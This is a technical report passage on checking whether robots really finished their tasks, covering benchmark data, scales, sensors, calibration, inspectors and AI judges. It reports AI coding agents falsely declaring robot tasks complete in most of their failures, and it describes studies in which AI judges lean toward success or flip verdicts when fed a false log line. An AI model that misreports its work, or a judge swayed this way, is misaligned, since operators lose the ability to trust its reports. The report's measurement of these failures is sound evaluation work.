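The last three rows cover only the first mission of each task in simulation. Bai and colleagues give no such rates for the real trials, but they describe one in which a program written by Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the spacing, and the agent falsely declared the task complete.

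A robot can fail less often and still falsely claim success in a larger share of its failures. On three of the command types, Claude Code succeeded in 57.8% of 90 episodes when it gave one action at a time, and in 75.6% when it wrote programs. False claims fell from 27 to 19, but failures fell by a larger proportion, from 38 to 22, so the share of failures that ended in a false claim rose from 71.1% to 86.4%.

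#### The fresh judge

The agent often already had pictures that showed the failure. In one simulated episode, Codex reported a chain of four upright dominoes, mentioned that one had fallen during handling, and declared the task done. To test how common this was, Bai and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra in a fresh session as an AI judge, which reads images and text and decides whether a task succeeded. The judge received the instruction, a hint and the last camera images sent to the agent, but not the agent's own account, which might have influenced it.

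The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It also confirmed 95.4% and 98.7% of their true claims, so it was not rejecting everything. For Codex, the judge and the agent were the same model, so an inability to interpret the images is unlikely to explain most of these errors. The agents made most of their false claims without another observation (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex), although the system had automatically supplied new images after each arm movement.

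These figures cover 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers left out six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, because the judge rejected many true completions of them. They also left out folding a T-shirt, which neither agent completed. The results therefore apply to tasks that can be judged from a final image, which not all warehouse tasks can.

#### Why checking single actions was not enough

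Bai and colleagues also tried checking each grasp and each placement as it happened, using only the robot's readings and camera measurements. The checks agreed with 88.6% of 149 labels that people had verified. They did better on grasps (97.3%) than placements (80.0%). If the errors were independent, the checks on four placements in a row would all be right about 41% of the time.

They compared three versions in 60 episodes each:

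| Version | Success | Failed episodes that ended in a claim |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 73.3% | 87.5% |
| Agent receives the results of the checks | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| Agent receives the results and the system retries failed actions | 66.7% | 75.0% |

The improvement in the last column is smaller than it looks. There were 14 false claims in 16 failures without checks, 13 in 16 when the checks were reported, and 15 in 20 when retries were added. Adding retries thus left more false claims than having no checks, though differences this small could easily be chance. Only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp.

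More accurate checks alone would probably not solve this, because a task can fail even when every action in it succeeds. A robot can grasp and place each domino correctly and still leave a gap too wide for the chain to fall. In the Tower of Hanoi, it can put a ring on the correct peg after an illegal move. In a warehouse, it can pick and place a case flawlessly when the order was for a different one.

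### How much a completion claim is worth

The value of a robot's claim of success depends on how often the robot makes it after succeeding and how often after failing. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the claim is worthless as evidence, because the robot makes it equally often in both cases.

The published percentages from RUIBench are enough to work this out. One mission of 30 tasks through 13 interfaces makes 390 episodes per agent, and the counts below are the whole numbers that fit the percentages. For Claude Code:

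1. It ended 94.6% of the 390 episodes with a completion claim, which is 369 claims.
2. Of these, 26.0% were false, so 96 claims were false and 273 were true.
3. The 96 false claims came from 82.1% of the failed episodes, so 117 episodes failed and 273 succeeded.
4. Before anyone reads the claim, the chance of success is 273 out of 390, or 70.0%.
5. After a claim, it is 273 out of 369, or 74.0%.
6. Every successful episode ended in a claim (100%), as did 82.1% of the failed ones. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.821, or about 1.22.

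The same steps for Codex give 358 claims of success, 78 false and 280 true. The false claims make up 70.9% of the failures, so 110 episodes failed and 280 succeeded. Knowing that Codex claimed success raises the chance that it succeeded from 71.8% to 78.2%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.41.

An agent's claim of success raised the probability that it had succeeded by about four points for one agent and six for the other. The fresh judge, looking at the same pictures, was better at separating true claims from false ones. It accepted 95.4% of Claude Code's true claims and 29.8% of its false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. The ratio for Codex was about 5.2. These ratios cover only the 23 tasks suited to the judge.

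Multiplying the odds of success by the ratio also gives the odds after a claim at other success rates. For example, a robot that succeeds in 95% of tasks has odds of 19 to 1, and multiplying by 1.22 gives about 23 to 1, or 95.9%. The operator could reasonably expect such a robot's tasks to succeed, but almost all of that confidence would come from its past record. If the ratio also held in the real trials, which nobody has reported, a claim would raise Claude Code's chance of success from 39.4% to about 44%.

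A missing completion claim was much more informative than a claim. By these counts, Claude Code ended 21 episodes without claiming completion and Codex ended 32, and all 53 had failed.

These figures all describe general-purpose agents on benchmark tasks, so they are not a reliable basis for estimating how often industrial robots fail or how many totes are missing from a warehouse.

### Why other tests give different rates

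In some tests, agents that failed were considerably less likely to claim success. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 675 attempts at 25 simulated tasks, with a hidden program that scored the physical outcome. GPT-6 Astra, again running in Codex, failed 20 of its 75 attempts and falsely claimed success in 3 of those 20 (15%). Claude Opus 5, running in two different software environments, falsely claimed success in 34% and 27% of its failures.

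A claim of success was stronger evidence here. For GPT-6 Astra, it raised the chance of success from 73.3% to 94.7%, a likelihood ratio of about 6.5. The ratios for the two versions of Claude Opus 5 were about 2.8 and 3.3. Opus's false-claim rates were lower partly because many of its failed attempts hit a limit before it could give a verdict. When it did give a verdict on a failed attempt, it claimed success about half the time.

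The same model, running in much the same agent software, falsely claimed success in 15% of its failures in one test and 71% in another. The tasks differed, but the wording of the final step may also have contributed. In CodeActionBench, the agent ended an attempt with a report and a separate yes-or-no answer about success. In RUIBench, it had to either declare the task done or give up, and neither option described a partial result. No one appears to have tested this explanation, although the experiment would be fairly cheap.

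Two further benchmarks show that the way a model's runs fail depends on the setting. In *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs and declared the task done in 24%, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 more often declared completion. In *RoboARC* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 gave up in about 86% of its failures and ran out of budget in nearly 2%, so at most about 12% could have ended in a false completion claim. GPT-6 Astra ran out of budget in 82% of its failures on the same benchmark.

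Vendors and critics therefore can't apply a false-claim rate from one setting to another. To find the likelihood ratio for its own robots, an operator has to compare their claims with reference results on its own tasks.

### What logs do well

Logs are better evidence about narrow facts, especially when a fixed program reads a sensor designed for the purpose. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, required more instrumentation to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room. The log of a factory tightening tool is similarly good evidence of torque and angle, though not of whether the right bolt is in the right hole.

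A robot's own instruments can reveal a false completion claim if they measure the result. Perseverance's onboard volume measurement and camera showed that its sample tube was empty. Both measured the contents of the tube, whereas the earlier readings concerned the drilling and handling.

After a failure, the log is often the best source for the cause. When NASA's drill on Mars left a sample tube empty, an outside camera would have shown the empty tube but not whether the drill had malfunctioned. Engineers compared the drill's readings with those from more than 100 test cores on Earth and found nothing unusual. That comparison and images of the hole and the ground led them to suspect the rock was the cause, so they chose a different type for the next attempt.

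In robot benchmarks too, a malformed request, a rejected plan, a lost message and an unmet physical condition can all be labeled "failed", as *RobotWorld* points out. To tell them apart, an investigator has to trace the request, the system's receipt for it and the state of the environment. Lyu and colleagues used such records to sort their 491 failed attempts. In 280, the robot was not confirmed to have reached the place where it needed to work. In 77, it arrived but was not confirmed to have control of the object. In 122, it had confirmed control but did not complete the step or later lost the result. The other 12 failed only on the final state of the gripper or remained unresolved. Some of this evidence came from the simulator's data on the scene, so a factory log would probably support a coarser breakdown.

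Logs are more useful if they record different kinds of evidence separately. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system for robot arms that checks separately whether the requested movement took place, whether the robot's body responded as expected, and whether the intended effect appeared. If something blocks the view of the result, the system records the effect as "unknown" instead of "no effect". An industrial log could likewise leave the result blank when no sensor measured it.

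A log can also supply exact times, software versions and settings, which an inspector cannot learn by looking at a shelf. If failures begin on a Tuesday afternoon, the log may show that the vendor installed an update at noon. Reports of failure also deserve attention, because in CodeActionBench the three configurations with published details reported failure 42 times, and 40 of those reports were correct.

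| Subject | What a log can establish alone | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Which command the software sent, and when | That the machine carried it out |
| Movement | What the joint and wheel sensors measured | That the robot was where its map placed it |
| Load | That a sensor detected a load of a certain weight | That it was the right item, complete and undamaged |
| Tightening | The torque and angle at the tool | That the right bolt is in the right hole |
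| Completion claim | That the software registered the task as finished | That the end-state condition is true |
| Reported failure | That the software registered a problem, which deserves a check | That the required result is missing |
| No error entry | That no program recorded an error | That nothing fell or broke |
| Human help | Changes of operating mode and button presses, if the software records them | That nobody helped in a way the robot could not detect |
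| Cause of a failure | The order of events, the software version and the settings | A physical cause that no sensor measured |
| After the task | The last reading before the robot left | That the item is still in place |

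## Measuring the result with instruments the robot does not control

A scale, a label reader or a person who opens a tote can establish some facts that a robot's log can't. How much each check adds depends on who controls it and whether it fails in the same cases as the robot.

### Degrees of independence

Suppose a warehouse wants to check that a robot has brought the right tote, with its case of hinges inside, to packing station 3. The table lists four kinds of check, from least to most independent.

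| Check | Example | What it can correct | Errors it may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reading from the same sensor | The robot weighs the tote on its forks again | Random noise | A wrong zero point, a bent mounting, a poor viewpoint |
| Another sensor on the robot | A reader on the robot scans the tote's barcode | Faults of the first sensor | The robot's map, clock and software, and the vendor's settings |
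| A fixed instrument owned by the operator | A scale in the conveyor at station 3 weighs the tote | Faults anywhere on the robot | Wrong entries in the operator's database |
| An instrument or person from a third party | An outside inspector opens the tote and counts | The operator's settings, and its interest in the result | A vague end-state condition, or a list of totes that the vendor chose |

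Readings from the robot's own sensors are not independent measurements, because the robot and its vendor control them. A fixed instrument may not be independent either. If the vendor installed a conveyor scale and can change its alarm limit over the internet, the scale is no more independent than the robot's sensors, even if the operator paid for it.

*The method of reflection-based marker detection and identification* describes a warehouse vehicle that checks its own docking. Its laser scanners find reflective markers on the legs of a station, and its software uses them to work out where to dock. After docking, the vehicle verifies its position the same way, which could reveal that the wheels slipped in the last metre. But if someone had mounted a marker 20 mm out of place, the approach and the check could both be wrong by the same 20 mm.

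### Why two checks can be worth little more than one

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks gives the share of failures that get past both only if the misses of one check are unrelated to those of the other. In that case, if each check misses 10% of failures, 1% get past both.

In an invented example, 1,000 totes each have an item missing. A camera on the robot and a fixed camera above the conveyor each miss 100 of them. In 60 of these totes, packing paper covers the gap, so neither camera can detect it. Each camera also misses 40 of the other 940 totes. If those misses are unrelated, about 1.7 totes are missed by both cameras (40 × 40 ÷ 940), which brings the total missed by both to about 62. That is six times the 10 expected from multiplying the two 10% miss rates. Nearly all of the 62 are due to the paper, so a third camera would hardly help, but a scale might.

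If two checks each miss a share *m* of failures, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*), where *r* is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same failures. When *m* is 10%, both checks miss 2.8% of failures if *r* is 0.2 and 5.5% if *r* is 0.5.

Two checks can miss the same failures even if they share no equipment, because some failures are hard to detect by any method. Suppose half of all failures are easy to detect and half are hard, and each check misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. Each check then misses 10% of failures overall. If nothing else links the checks, both miss about 1.6% of failures, compared with 1% if every failure were equally hard to detect.

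An operator can measure how often both checks miss the same fault by sending totes with known faults through them and counting the totes that pass both. The test should include faults that are hard to detect, such as a missing item under the paper, because easy faults alone would make the checks look more independent than they are.

### Scales

A scale on the packing line measures the total weight of an order. Software compares this with the expected weight, which is the sum of the stored weights of the products, carton and packing material. The scale can't distinguish products of the same weight, such as two shades of one lipstick.

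In *The Last Few Percent* (2026), Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Wulfmeier write that roughly 1% of orders still go out with errors, depending on the process, and that most checks today rely on weight. They say scales have trouble with light items and need perfect data on the weight of each item. They work for Nomagic, a robotics company that has a commercial reason to point this out because it sells a camera-based order checker, but simple arithmetic supports both criticisms of scales.

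The numbers in this example are invented. The packed weights of correct orders follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the expected weight, with a standard deviation of 10.7 g. An alarm stops any order more than 25 g too light or too heavy.

1. The limit of 25 g is 2.34 standard deviations from the expected weight. About 1% of correct orders lie beyond it on each side, so about 2% raise a false alarm.
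2. If a 12 g item is missing, such orders are on average 12 g too light. One of them raises the alarm if it happens to be at least another 13 g light, which is 1.21 standard deviations. This occurs about 11% of the time.
3. If a 50 g item is missing, the alarm catches about 99% of the orders.

A pass is almost no evidence that the 12 g item is in the carton, because correct orders pass 98% of the time and orders without the item pass 89% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Tightening the limit to 12 g would catch about half of the missing items but would also stop 26% of correct orders.

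A better scale would not help much. Suppose the standard deviations are 8 g for the carton's weight, 6 g for the packing paper, 3.5 g for the products and 1.5 g for the scale's error. If these variations are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 10.7 g. With a perfect scale, it would still be 10.6 g.

Moving the scale would help more. If the operator weighs the carton empty and again before the paper goes in, the difference varies only with the products and the two weighings, and its standard deviation is about 4.1 g. An alarm set at 9.5 g would then still stop about 2% of correct orders but catch about 73% of missing 12 g items. But the check would no longer cover anything that happens while someone adds the paper and closes the carton.

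Errors in the stored weights also cause false alarms. If a supplier changes its packaging and a product becomes 10 g lighter than its weight in the database, the false alarm rate with the original 25 g limit rises from 2% to about 8% for one-unit orders, and nearly every correct five-unit order triggers an alarm. If the robot checks its load against the same database, its check has the same error.

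### Nomagic's order checker

Nomagic's alternative uses camera images to count the items in packed orders. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Wulfmeier say it passed its final acceptance test at a pharmaceutical site and is going into use on 150,000 orders a day. They claim it flags over 98% of orders with a missing or extra item and wrongly flags under 0.8% of correct orders.

If 1% of those 150,000 orders were wrong, the system would flag about 1,470 of the 1,500 wrong orders and up to about 1,190 correct ones, so nearly half of its alarms could be false. The best general-purpose models that Nomagic tried wrongly flagged more than 8% of correct orders, which would mean almost 12,000 unnecessary inspections a day.

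These are the vendor's own figures. The account omits how many orders the acceptance test included and how their true contents were determined. The 98% covers only counting errors. In the pharmaceutical work Nomagic describes, wrong quantities make up more than 95% of the errors that still get through, but a site with many similar products might have a different mix of errors.

Nomagic's engineers found that general-purpose models detected far fewer errors when given the list of what each order should contain, because the models tended to report that the order matched the list. This finding applies to any kind of check. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Wulfmeier say they designed their system to use the list to interpret ambiguous images, but not to override what an image shows.

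### Recounts, barcodes and radio tags

People can make the same mistake. A worker who knows that a bin should hold 12 boxes may count 12 when there are 11. In a blind recount, the worker gets the location but not the expected number, and someone else compares the count with that number afterwards.

A recount shows how many units are in a location, and usually which product they are, but only at the moment of counting. If a picker takes a box after the robot leaves, a correct delivery will look like an error. The recount should therefore follow soon after the robot's visit, or the operator should block the location until the recount is done.

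A fixed barcode reader records which label passed it and when. It needs a clear view of the label, and it can't detect whether the box is full, empty or packed with something else. If a worker put the wrong label on a tote when it arrived, readers on the robot and the conveyor will both report the wrong product. Fixed readers are most useful at transfer points, such as where a robot passes a tote to a conveyor.

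Radio tags (RFID) respond to a radio signal, so a reader can register many at once through cardboard. Metal and liquids can block the signal, however, so goods may be present even when the reader misses their tags. The reader may also pick up a tag from the next pallet, so a successful reading doesn't prove that the goods are on this one. A doorway that all goods must pass through is a good place for a reader, if the operator can keep other tagged goods out of range.

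A barcode reader and a scale complement each other because they usually miss different failures. If the label is right and the case of hinges is missing, the tote passes the barcode reader, but the scale shows that it is too light.

### Dimensions, torque and end-of-line tests

Factories more often need to know whether a part is in the right place and properly attached. Gauges, laser scanners and coordinate measuring machines (which touch or scan a part at chosen points) can check the part's size and position, but not whether it works or how firmly it is attached.

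The best time for a dimensional check is after the robot releases the part and before the next step makes an error expensive to fix. For example, Figure's target at BMW was to place parts within 5 mm, and a gauge on the fixture could check this before the welding robots start. Temperature matters for finer work because a one-metre steel part grows by roughly a tenth of a millimetre when it warms by 10°C.

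A robot's tightening tool reports its own torque, so an independent check needs another instrument. The operator can put a separate torque sensor between the tool and the bolt and compare the two readings. Or a worker can apply a calibrated wrench afterwards and note the torque at which the bolt starts to turn further. That value won't match the tool's exactly, partly because the joint settles after tightening, and the check itself turns the bolt slightly.

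Neither method measures how hard the bolt clamps the parts together. Most of the torque goes into overcoming friction, so oil or dirt on the thread can change the clamping force without changing the torque. Torque checks belong right after tightening, before other parts cover the bolt.

An end-of-line test operates the finished product, for instance by raising and lowering a car window or putting a pipe under pressure. It can reveal faults that nobody thought to list. It may miss a bolt that holds today but will work loose within a month, and it may not show which of forty workstations caused a fault. The test bench can also share an error with the robot. If the factory's production system sends the same wrong target value to the tightening tool and to the bench, both will accept a wrongly tightened bolt.

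### Tracking a robot from outside

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has compared the position a mobile robot reports with external measurements. *Continuous Mobile Manipulator Performance Measurement Data* (Aboul-Enein, Medeiros and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which researchers drove the robot by joystick to seven stops in a laboratory, three times each, and recorded its position from both sources. The external system used 20 cameras to track reflective markers on the robot. Its readings are repeatable to about 0.022 mm for a stationary object and 0.26 mm for a moving one.

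The two positions typically differed by 15 to 20 mm, and by 41 mm at most. The robot's localization score, which is the percentage of its laser readings that match its map, stayed above the manufacturer's recommended 80% throughout, so a good score did not rule out an error of about 4 cm. An error of that size wouldn't put a tote in the wrong bay, but it could matter for a robot that has to fit a peg into a hole.

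Even this comparison could not reveal every error. The researchers had to align the robot's map with the tracking system's coordinates, and they chose the alignment that best fitted the same 21 recordings. This removes any shift common to all the positions. If every position on the robot's map were 50 mm too far left, the two sets of positions could still match. To check whether a robot is at rack R-14, an operator has to measure its position from the rack itself.

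The size of the error varies widely between models. *A comparative study on the accuracy & repeatability of mobile robotic platforms* (Nabi Pour, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models under controlled conditions with a laser tracker accurate to about 6 micrometres. The median error at rest ranged from 8.2 mm for KUKA's KMP-1500 to 63.5 mm for Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. Sideways deviation while moving ranged from 6.9 mm for the KMP-1500 to 112.1 mm for Spot. The Clearpath Husky estimated its position from its wheels alone, and the researchers could not align its data with the tracker's.

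The intended use was inspecting aircraft parts, which requires positioning to within 0.2 to 1.0 mm. None of the five bases achieves that alone, so each would need extra sensors near the work. Nabi Pour and colleagues also criticise an earlier study for reporting a robot's "distance error" without explaining how the true distance was measured. A buyer could also ask how the true value was measured for any accuracy figure in a brochure.

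External tracking is hard to extend to a whole building. *Passive wheels*, a study of a new positioning system for driverless vehicles, used twelve cameras for an area of about 8 by 6 metres. NIST used 20 for a room of 9 by 22 metres. At NIST's density, a warehouse of 10,000 square metres would need about 1,000 cameras, without allowing for racks that block the view. The NIST team also had to cover stray reflections, including a light on the robot. Camera tracking is therefore more practical in a test area or at one important dock. It measures the robot's position but not what the robot carries.

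Nabi Pour and colleagues describe a cheaper method that uses printed tags and the robot's onboard camera, but it depends on one of the robot's own sensors and is less reliable for errors below about 14 mm.

### ASTM's tests for mobile robots

For docking, a printed grid can replace the cameras. ASTM International, a standards body, has a committee called F45 for driverless industrial vehicles, which it calls A-UGVs. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Confirming the Docking Performance of A-UGVs* (2021) works as follows:

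1. Whoever requests the test chooses a starting place, a dock, the largest acceptable errors and a time limit.
2. A technician puts marks on the vehicle, such as two downward-pointing cones, and lays grids on the floor at the dock. The centre of each grid is the point where a mark should end up. One example allows 50 mm in the direction of travel and 40 mm sideways.
3. The vehicle drives to the dock, and the technician reads the positions of the marks on the grids. The difference between the two marks shows whether the vehicle has turned.
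4. A run succeeds only if every error is within its limit. The test requires at least 29 successes in a row, and more if the requester wants greater confidence.

The marks may serve only to record the vehicle's location. A camera or other device can replace the manual readings, but the vehicle must not use it to navigate. If the vehicle uses part of the dock to navigate, the test report must include this fact.

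ASTM calls the permitted errors "repeatability margins", but the test also requires accuracy. A vehicle that stopped 80 mm to the left 29 times would be perfectly repeatable but would still fail, because the grid measures distance from a physical point at the dock.

If the vehicle leans by one degree, a mark one metre above the floor shifts by 17 mm. ASTM gives working heights of up to 8 metres for forklift vehicles, where the same lean would shift the forks by about 140 mm. A good result on the floor grid is therefore weak evidence that the forks will line up with a high shelf, and ASTM allows for an additional test at working height.

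In ASTM's *New Standard Will Help Determine Maneuverability of Automatic Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, committee member Sam Reed says buyers can use the docking test for acceptance and manufacturers can use it for validation. A companion standard, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Navigation* (2021), covers driving within a defined area and is also meant for checks during maintenance. An operator could repeat both tests after a repair or a map change. They show what a vehicle can do under test conditions, but they don't verify that it completed a particular delivery.

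ASTM is extending this work to mobile manipulators, which are robot arms on moving bases. *ASTM developing testing standards for mobile manipulators* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2024) describes a test table on which the arm follows an S-shaped path or inserts pegs while the base moves around the table. The table can tilt, and a shaker can add vibration. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Measuring Mobile Manipulator Performance* (2025) sets out how to record the workpiece used in such tests, so that others can reproduce it. The planned standards don't cover grippers, payloads or the behaviour of fleets, so a robot that does well in these tests may still drop parcels.

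The independence of a standard test depends on who runs it. NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, a proposal from April 2026, would let manufacturers test their own robots on NIST's apparatus or have them tested at NIST or another facility. NIST plans to publish combined results, and data-sharing agreements will protect the manufacturers' intellectual property. A buyer may therefore have to ask the vendor how a particular robot performed and who ran the test.

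### Calibration and uncertainty

Calibration means comparing an instrument with a reference whose value is known more accurately. For a scale, the reference is a set of test weights. Before each use, the NIST team recalibrated its cameras with a wand and a square of known dimensions. Calibration can reveal a fixed offset that repeated readings can't. It should cover the range that matters, since a scale that weighs a 20 kg test weight correctly may be unable to register a 12 g change.

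A calibration certificate describes the instrument on the day of the test. If a scale passes on Monday and fails on Friday, all the results in between are in doubt. A short daily check with one test weight limits how many orders the operator would have to re-examine.

Even a calibrated instrument has some measurement uncertainty, which is the range around a reading in which the true value plausibly lies. Instrument makers often state a range that covers about 95% of cases. How small the uncertainty needs to be depends on the tolerance, the largest error that the end-state condition allows.

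Suppose a tote must stand within 25 mm of the centre of its bay, and a fixed laser sensor measures this with an uncertainty of 5 mm. A reading of 18 mm is a pass and one of 33 mm is a fail. At 23 mm the true value could be anywhere from 18 to 28 mm, so the result is undetermined. The operator and vendor should agree beforehand how to treat such readings. They could pass only readings up to 20 mm, which protects the operator from bad placements, or fail only readings above 30 mm, which protects the vendor from unfair rejections.

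With a tolerance of 25 mm and an uncertainty of 20 mm, only readings below 5 mm would be clear passes, and the sensor would be nearly useless for this purpose. A common rule of thumb is that the tolerance should be at least four times the uncertainty. By that standard, the robot in the NIST laboratory could not have used its own position data to judge whether it was within 25 mm of its target.

Each measurement also has to be matched to the right task. The NIST researchers could not assume that the robot's clock agreed with the tracking computer's, partly because a firewall setting had blocked a connection. On a busy conveyor, if the clocks differ by a few seconds, one tote's weight could be recorded for the next. Matching the reading to the completion claim by tote number avoids this problem. Nieves argues that inspection results should be shared across the site's systems instead of kept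 in separate vendor dashboards, which would make this matching easier.

### People as inspectors

A human inspector can notice things that no instrument on the line measures, such as a leaking bottle, a crushed corner or a product in the wrong colour. In Amazon's Stow study, damage labels came only from human annotators. Inspectors are most useful where the end-state condition involves appearance, and where other checks disagree.

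Inspectors also get tired, and they may overlook rare faults. Aboul-Enein and colleagues made only 21 recordings, but they thought operator fatigue might explain a slight upward trend in their level readings. They had visited the stops in random order, which should keep such a trend from distorting the comparison between stops. A warehouse operator could similarly shuffle totes from different robots, so that one robot's work doesn't always reach the inspector at the end of a shift.

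Having two people score the same results separately tests both the inspectors and the wording of the end-state condition. In a hypothetical trial with 100 totes, both inspectors pass 90 and both fail 2. Each also fails 4 totes that the other passes. Their overall agreement is high, at 92 of the 100 totes, but they agree on only 2 of the 10 that at least one of them failed.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each inspector passed 94% of the totes, so two people passing totes at random at that rate would agree 88.7% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (92 − 88.7) ÷ (100 − 88.7), or about 0.29.

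The operator should also give each inspector some of the same totes again a few days later, without mentioning it. If an inspector reverses many of their own verdicts, the cause may be poor lighting or too little time per tote. If each inspector is consistent but the two disagree, they probably interpret the end-state condition differently. Two inspectors can also agree and both be wrong, so whoever plants the bad results in the trial should keep a record of them to check the verdicts against.

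## Using cameras and AI models to judge the result

A large warehouse has too many totes for people to open, but cameras can photograph them all, and an AI model can compare each photograph with the end-state condition. The model's error rate depends heavily on the task and the camera's view, so an operator has to measure it on site before relying on the results.

### Setting up a judge

In the invented warehouse where a robot brings a case of hinges to packing station 3, the procedure could look like this:

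1. The operator goes through the end-state condition and marks what a picture can settle. A photograph from above can show whether a case is in the open tote and whether its corners are crushed. It can't show how many hinges are in a sealed case, so a scale or a person has to check that part.
2. The operator mounts its own cameras where neither the robot nor the walls of the tote hide the important details, and takes the pictures after the robot has left. If one object can hide another, it adds a second angle.
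3. The judge receives the pictures and a separate question for each part of the condition, such as "Is any corner of the case crushed?" It can answer yes, no or "cannot tell".
4. Two people label a few hundred results from the same cameras without seeing the judge's answers. The operator then counts how many of the successes the judge passed and, separately, how many of the failures. Real failures may be rare, so it plants some, including ones that are hard to see.
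5. A person decides every "cannot tell" and also looks at a random share of the confident passes. Otherwise a false pass might not come to light until a customer complained.

The AI model judging the result should not be given the expected quantity, just as a worker doing a blind recount is not. The model can count the cases in the tote, and ordinary software can compare that count with the order.

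If packing paper covers the case in the picture, a judge limited to yes or no has to guess. Allowing it to answer "unclear" avoids this and can also prompt another look. In the robot controller that Lou and colleagues built, an unresolved condition can lead the model to request a new observation. A warehouse could similarly try a second camera before calling a person. The remaining work may be manageable. If 4% of 3,000 totes a day stay unclear and a person spends a minute on each, the checks take two hours a day.

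Some AI judges return a probability of success instead of a yes or no. An operator could accept everything above 95%, reject everything below 10% and have people check the rest. This only works if the probabilities match actual success rates, so that about nine in ten results scored near 90% are successes.

### FailBench: the same judge on different tasks

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 AI judges on 2,197 recorded robot attempts, of which 1,176 were failures and 1,021 were successes. The recordings came from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and 2 simulated, and three quarters of the failures happened naturally instead of being staged. Each judge received the robot's instruction and a visual record of the attempt, and answered whether the robot had succeeded. The correct labels came from the publishers of each source. The researchers inspected about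 a quarter of the samples and replaced those whose labels were wrong or ambiguous.

They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: successes that the judge passed and failures that it rejected. Guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. The averages hide large differences between sources:

| Type of attempt in FailBench | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B-it | Mean of all 13 judges |
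|---|---|---|---|
| A person drives the arm and makes mistakes on purpose | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| A learned policy controls a Franka arm | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| People drive various arms in ordinary data collection | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| People drive an arm to assemble parts on a task board | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. They did badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole, because the contact area may occupy only a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole workspace. No judge scored above 0.60 on assembly. This is a strong reason for factories to check insertion with a gauge or force reading instead of a general camera view.

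Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a judge mostly passes failures or rejects successes. One source contains only failures, and Gemini 3 Flash passed 18 of the 30, although it had the best average overall. Navasardyan and colleagues also studied Gemma-4-31B-it's written reasoning and found that the model leaned towards success when the evidence was ambiguous. More reasoning effort did not remove this bias. Their judges had to answer yes or no, so the results don't show whether a "cannot tell" option would have prevented some of these errors.

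A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 would be hard to use in a warehouse where most tasks succeed. Suppose 950 of 1,000 tasks succeed and the judge correctly classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures. It would reject about 39 of the 50 failures but also about 219 successes, so only about 15% of its rejections would be correct.

Cropping the pictures to the area that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. Neither method helped much with assembly.

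These results probably understate what newer models can do. In RUIBench, the fresh GPT-6 Astra judge reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.83 on one agent's completion claims and 0.90 on the other's, but this was in simulation, on tasks chosen because a final image shows the outcome. FailBench also covers only arms with two-finger grippers working on tabletops, so it doesn't include forklift robots or shelves of fabric bins.

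Training a judge specifically for robots does not guarantee better results elsewhere. In FailBench, the five judges built to detect robot failures all scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy for a judge trained on 52,598 records and tested on new attempts by the same model of robot. Chen also measured how reliably the judge scored successes above failures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The judge scored 0.993 on that robot but 0.890 on attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, slightly below the 0.900 the model scored before this training. Such training may therefore be worthwhile for a site with one type of robot, but only testing the judge against labels from that site can show whether it worked.

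### Withholding the robot's log from the judge

Giving an AI judge the robot's log along with the pictures can sway its verdict. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, tested the effect of one line of log text. They used 240 short intervals from robot videos that people had already labelled, half showing the robot getting closer to its goal and half showing it losing progress. Three vision-language judges saw up to 12 frames of each interval and decided which was happening.

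The researchers then added a false line to the intervals in which the robot lost progress, stating that it was advancing the task. For comparison, they used a neutral line of similar length about how the camera had recorded the frames. An interval's length and position in the video could reveal the answer, so their main results include only intervals that a judge assessed correctly when shown both forwards and in reverse.

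| Judge | Correct verdicts tested | Flipped with the progress line | Flipped with the neutral line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 9.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 18.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 35.2 points |

The neutral column matters because some verdicts change even without added text. Gemini changed 6 of its 95 when Zhao and Yang simply asked again. Each judge was also tested on a different set of intervals. On the 56 intervals that all three judged correctly, the effect on Gemini nearly disappeared, while the other two still changed their verdicts 16 and 21 percentage points more often. False claims of completion that the researchers selected for their effect changed one judge's verdicts far more often than unrelated log lines did, but had no detectable effect on another's.

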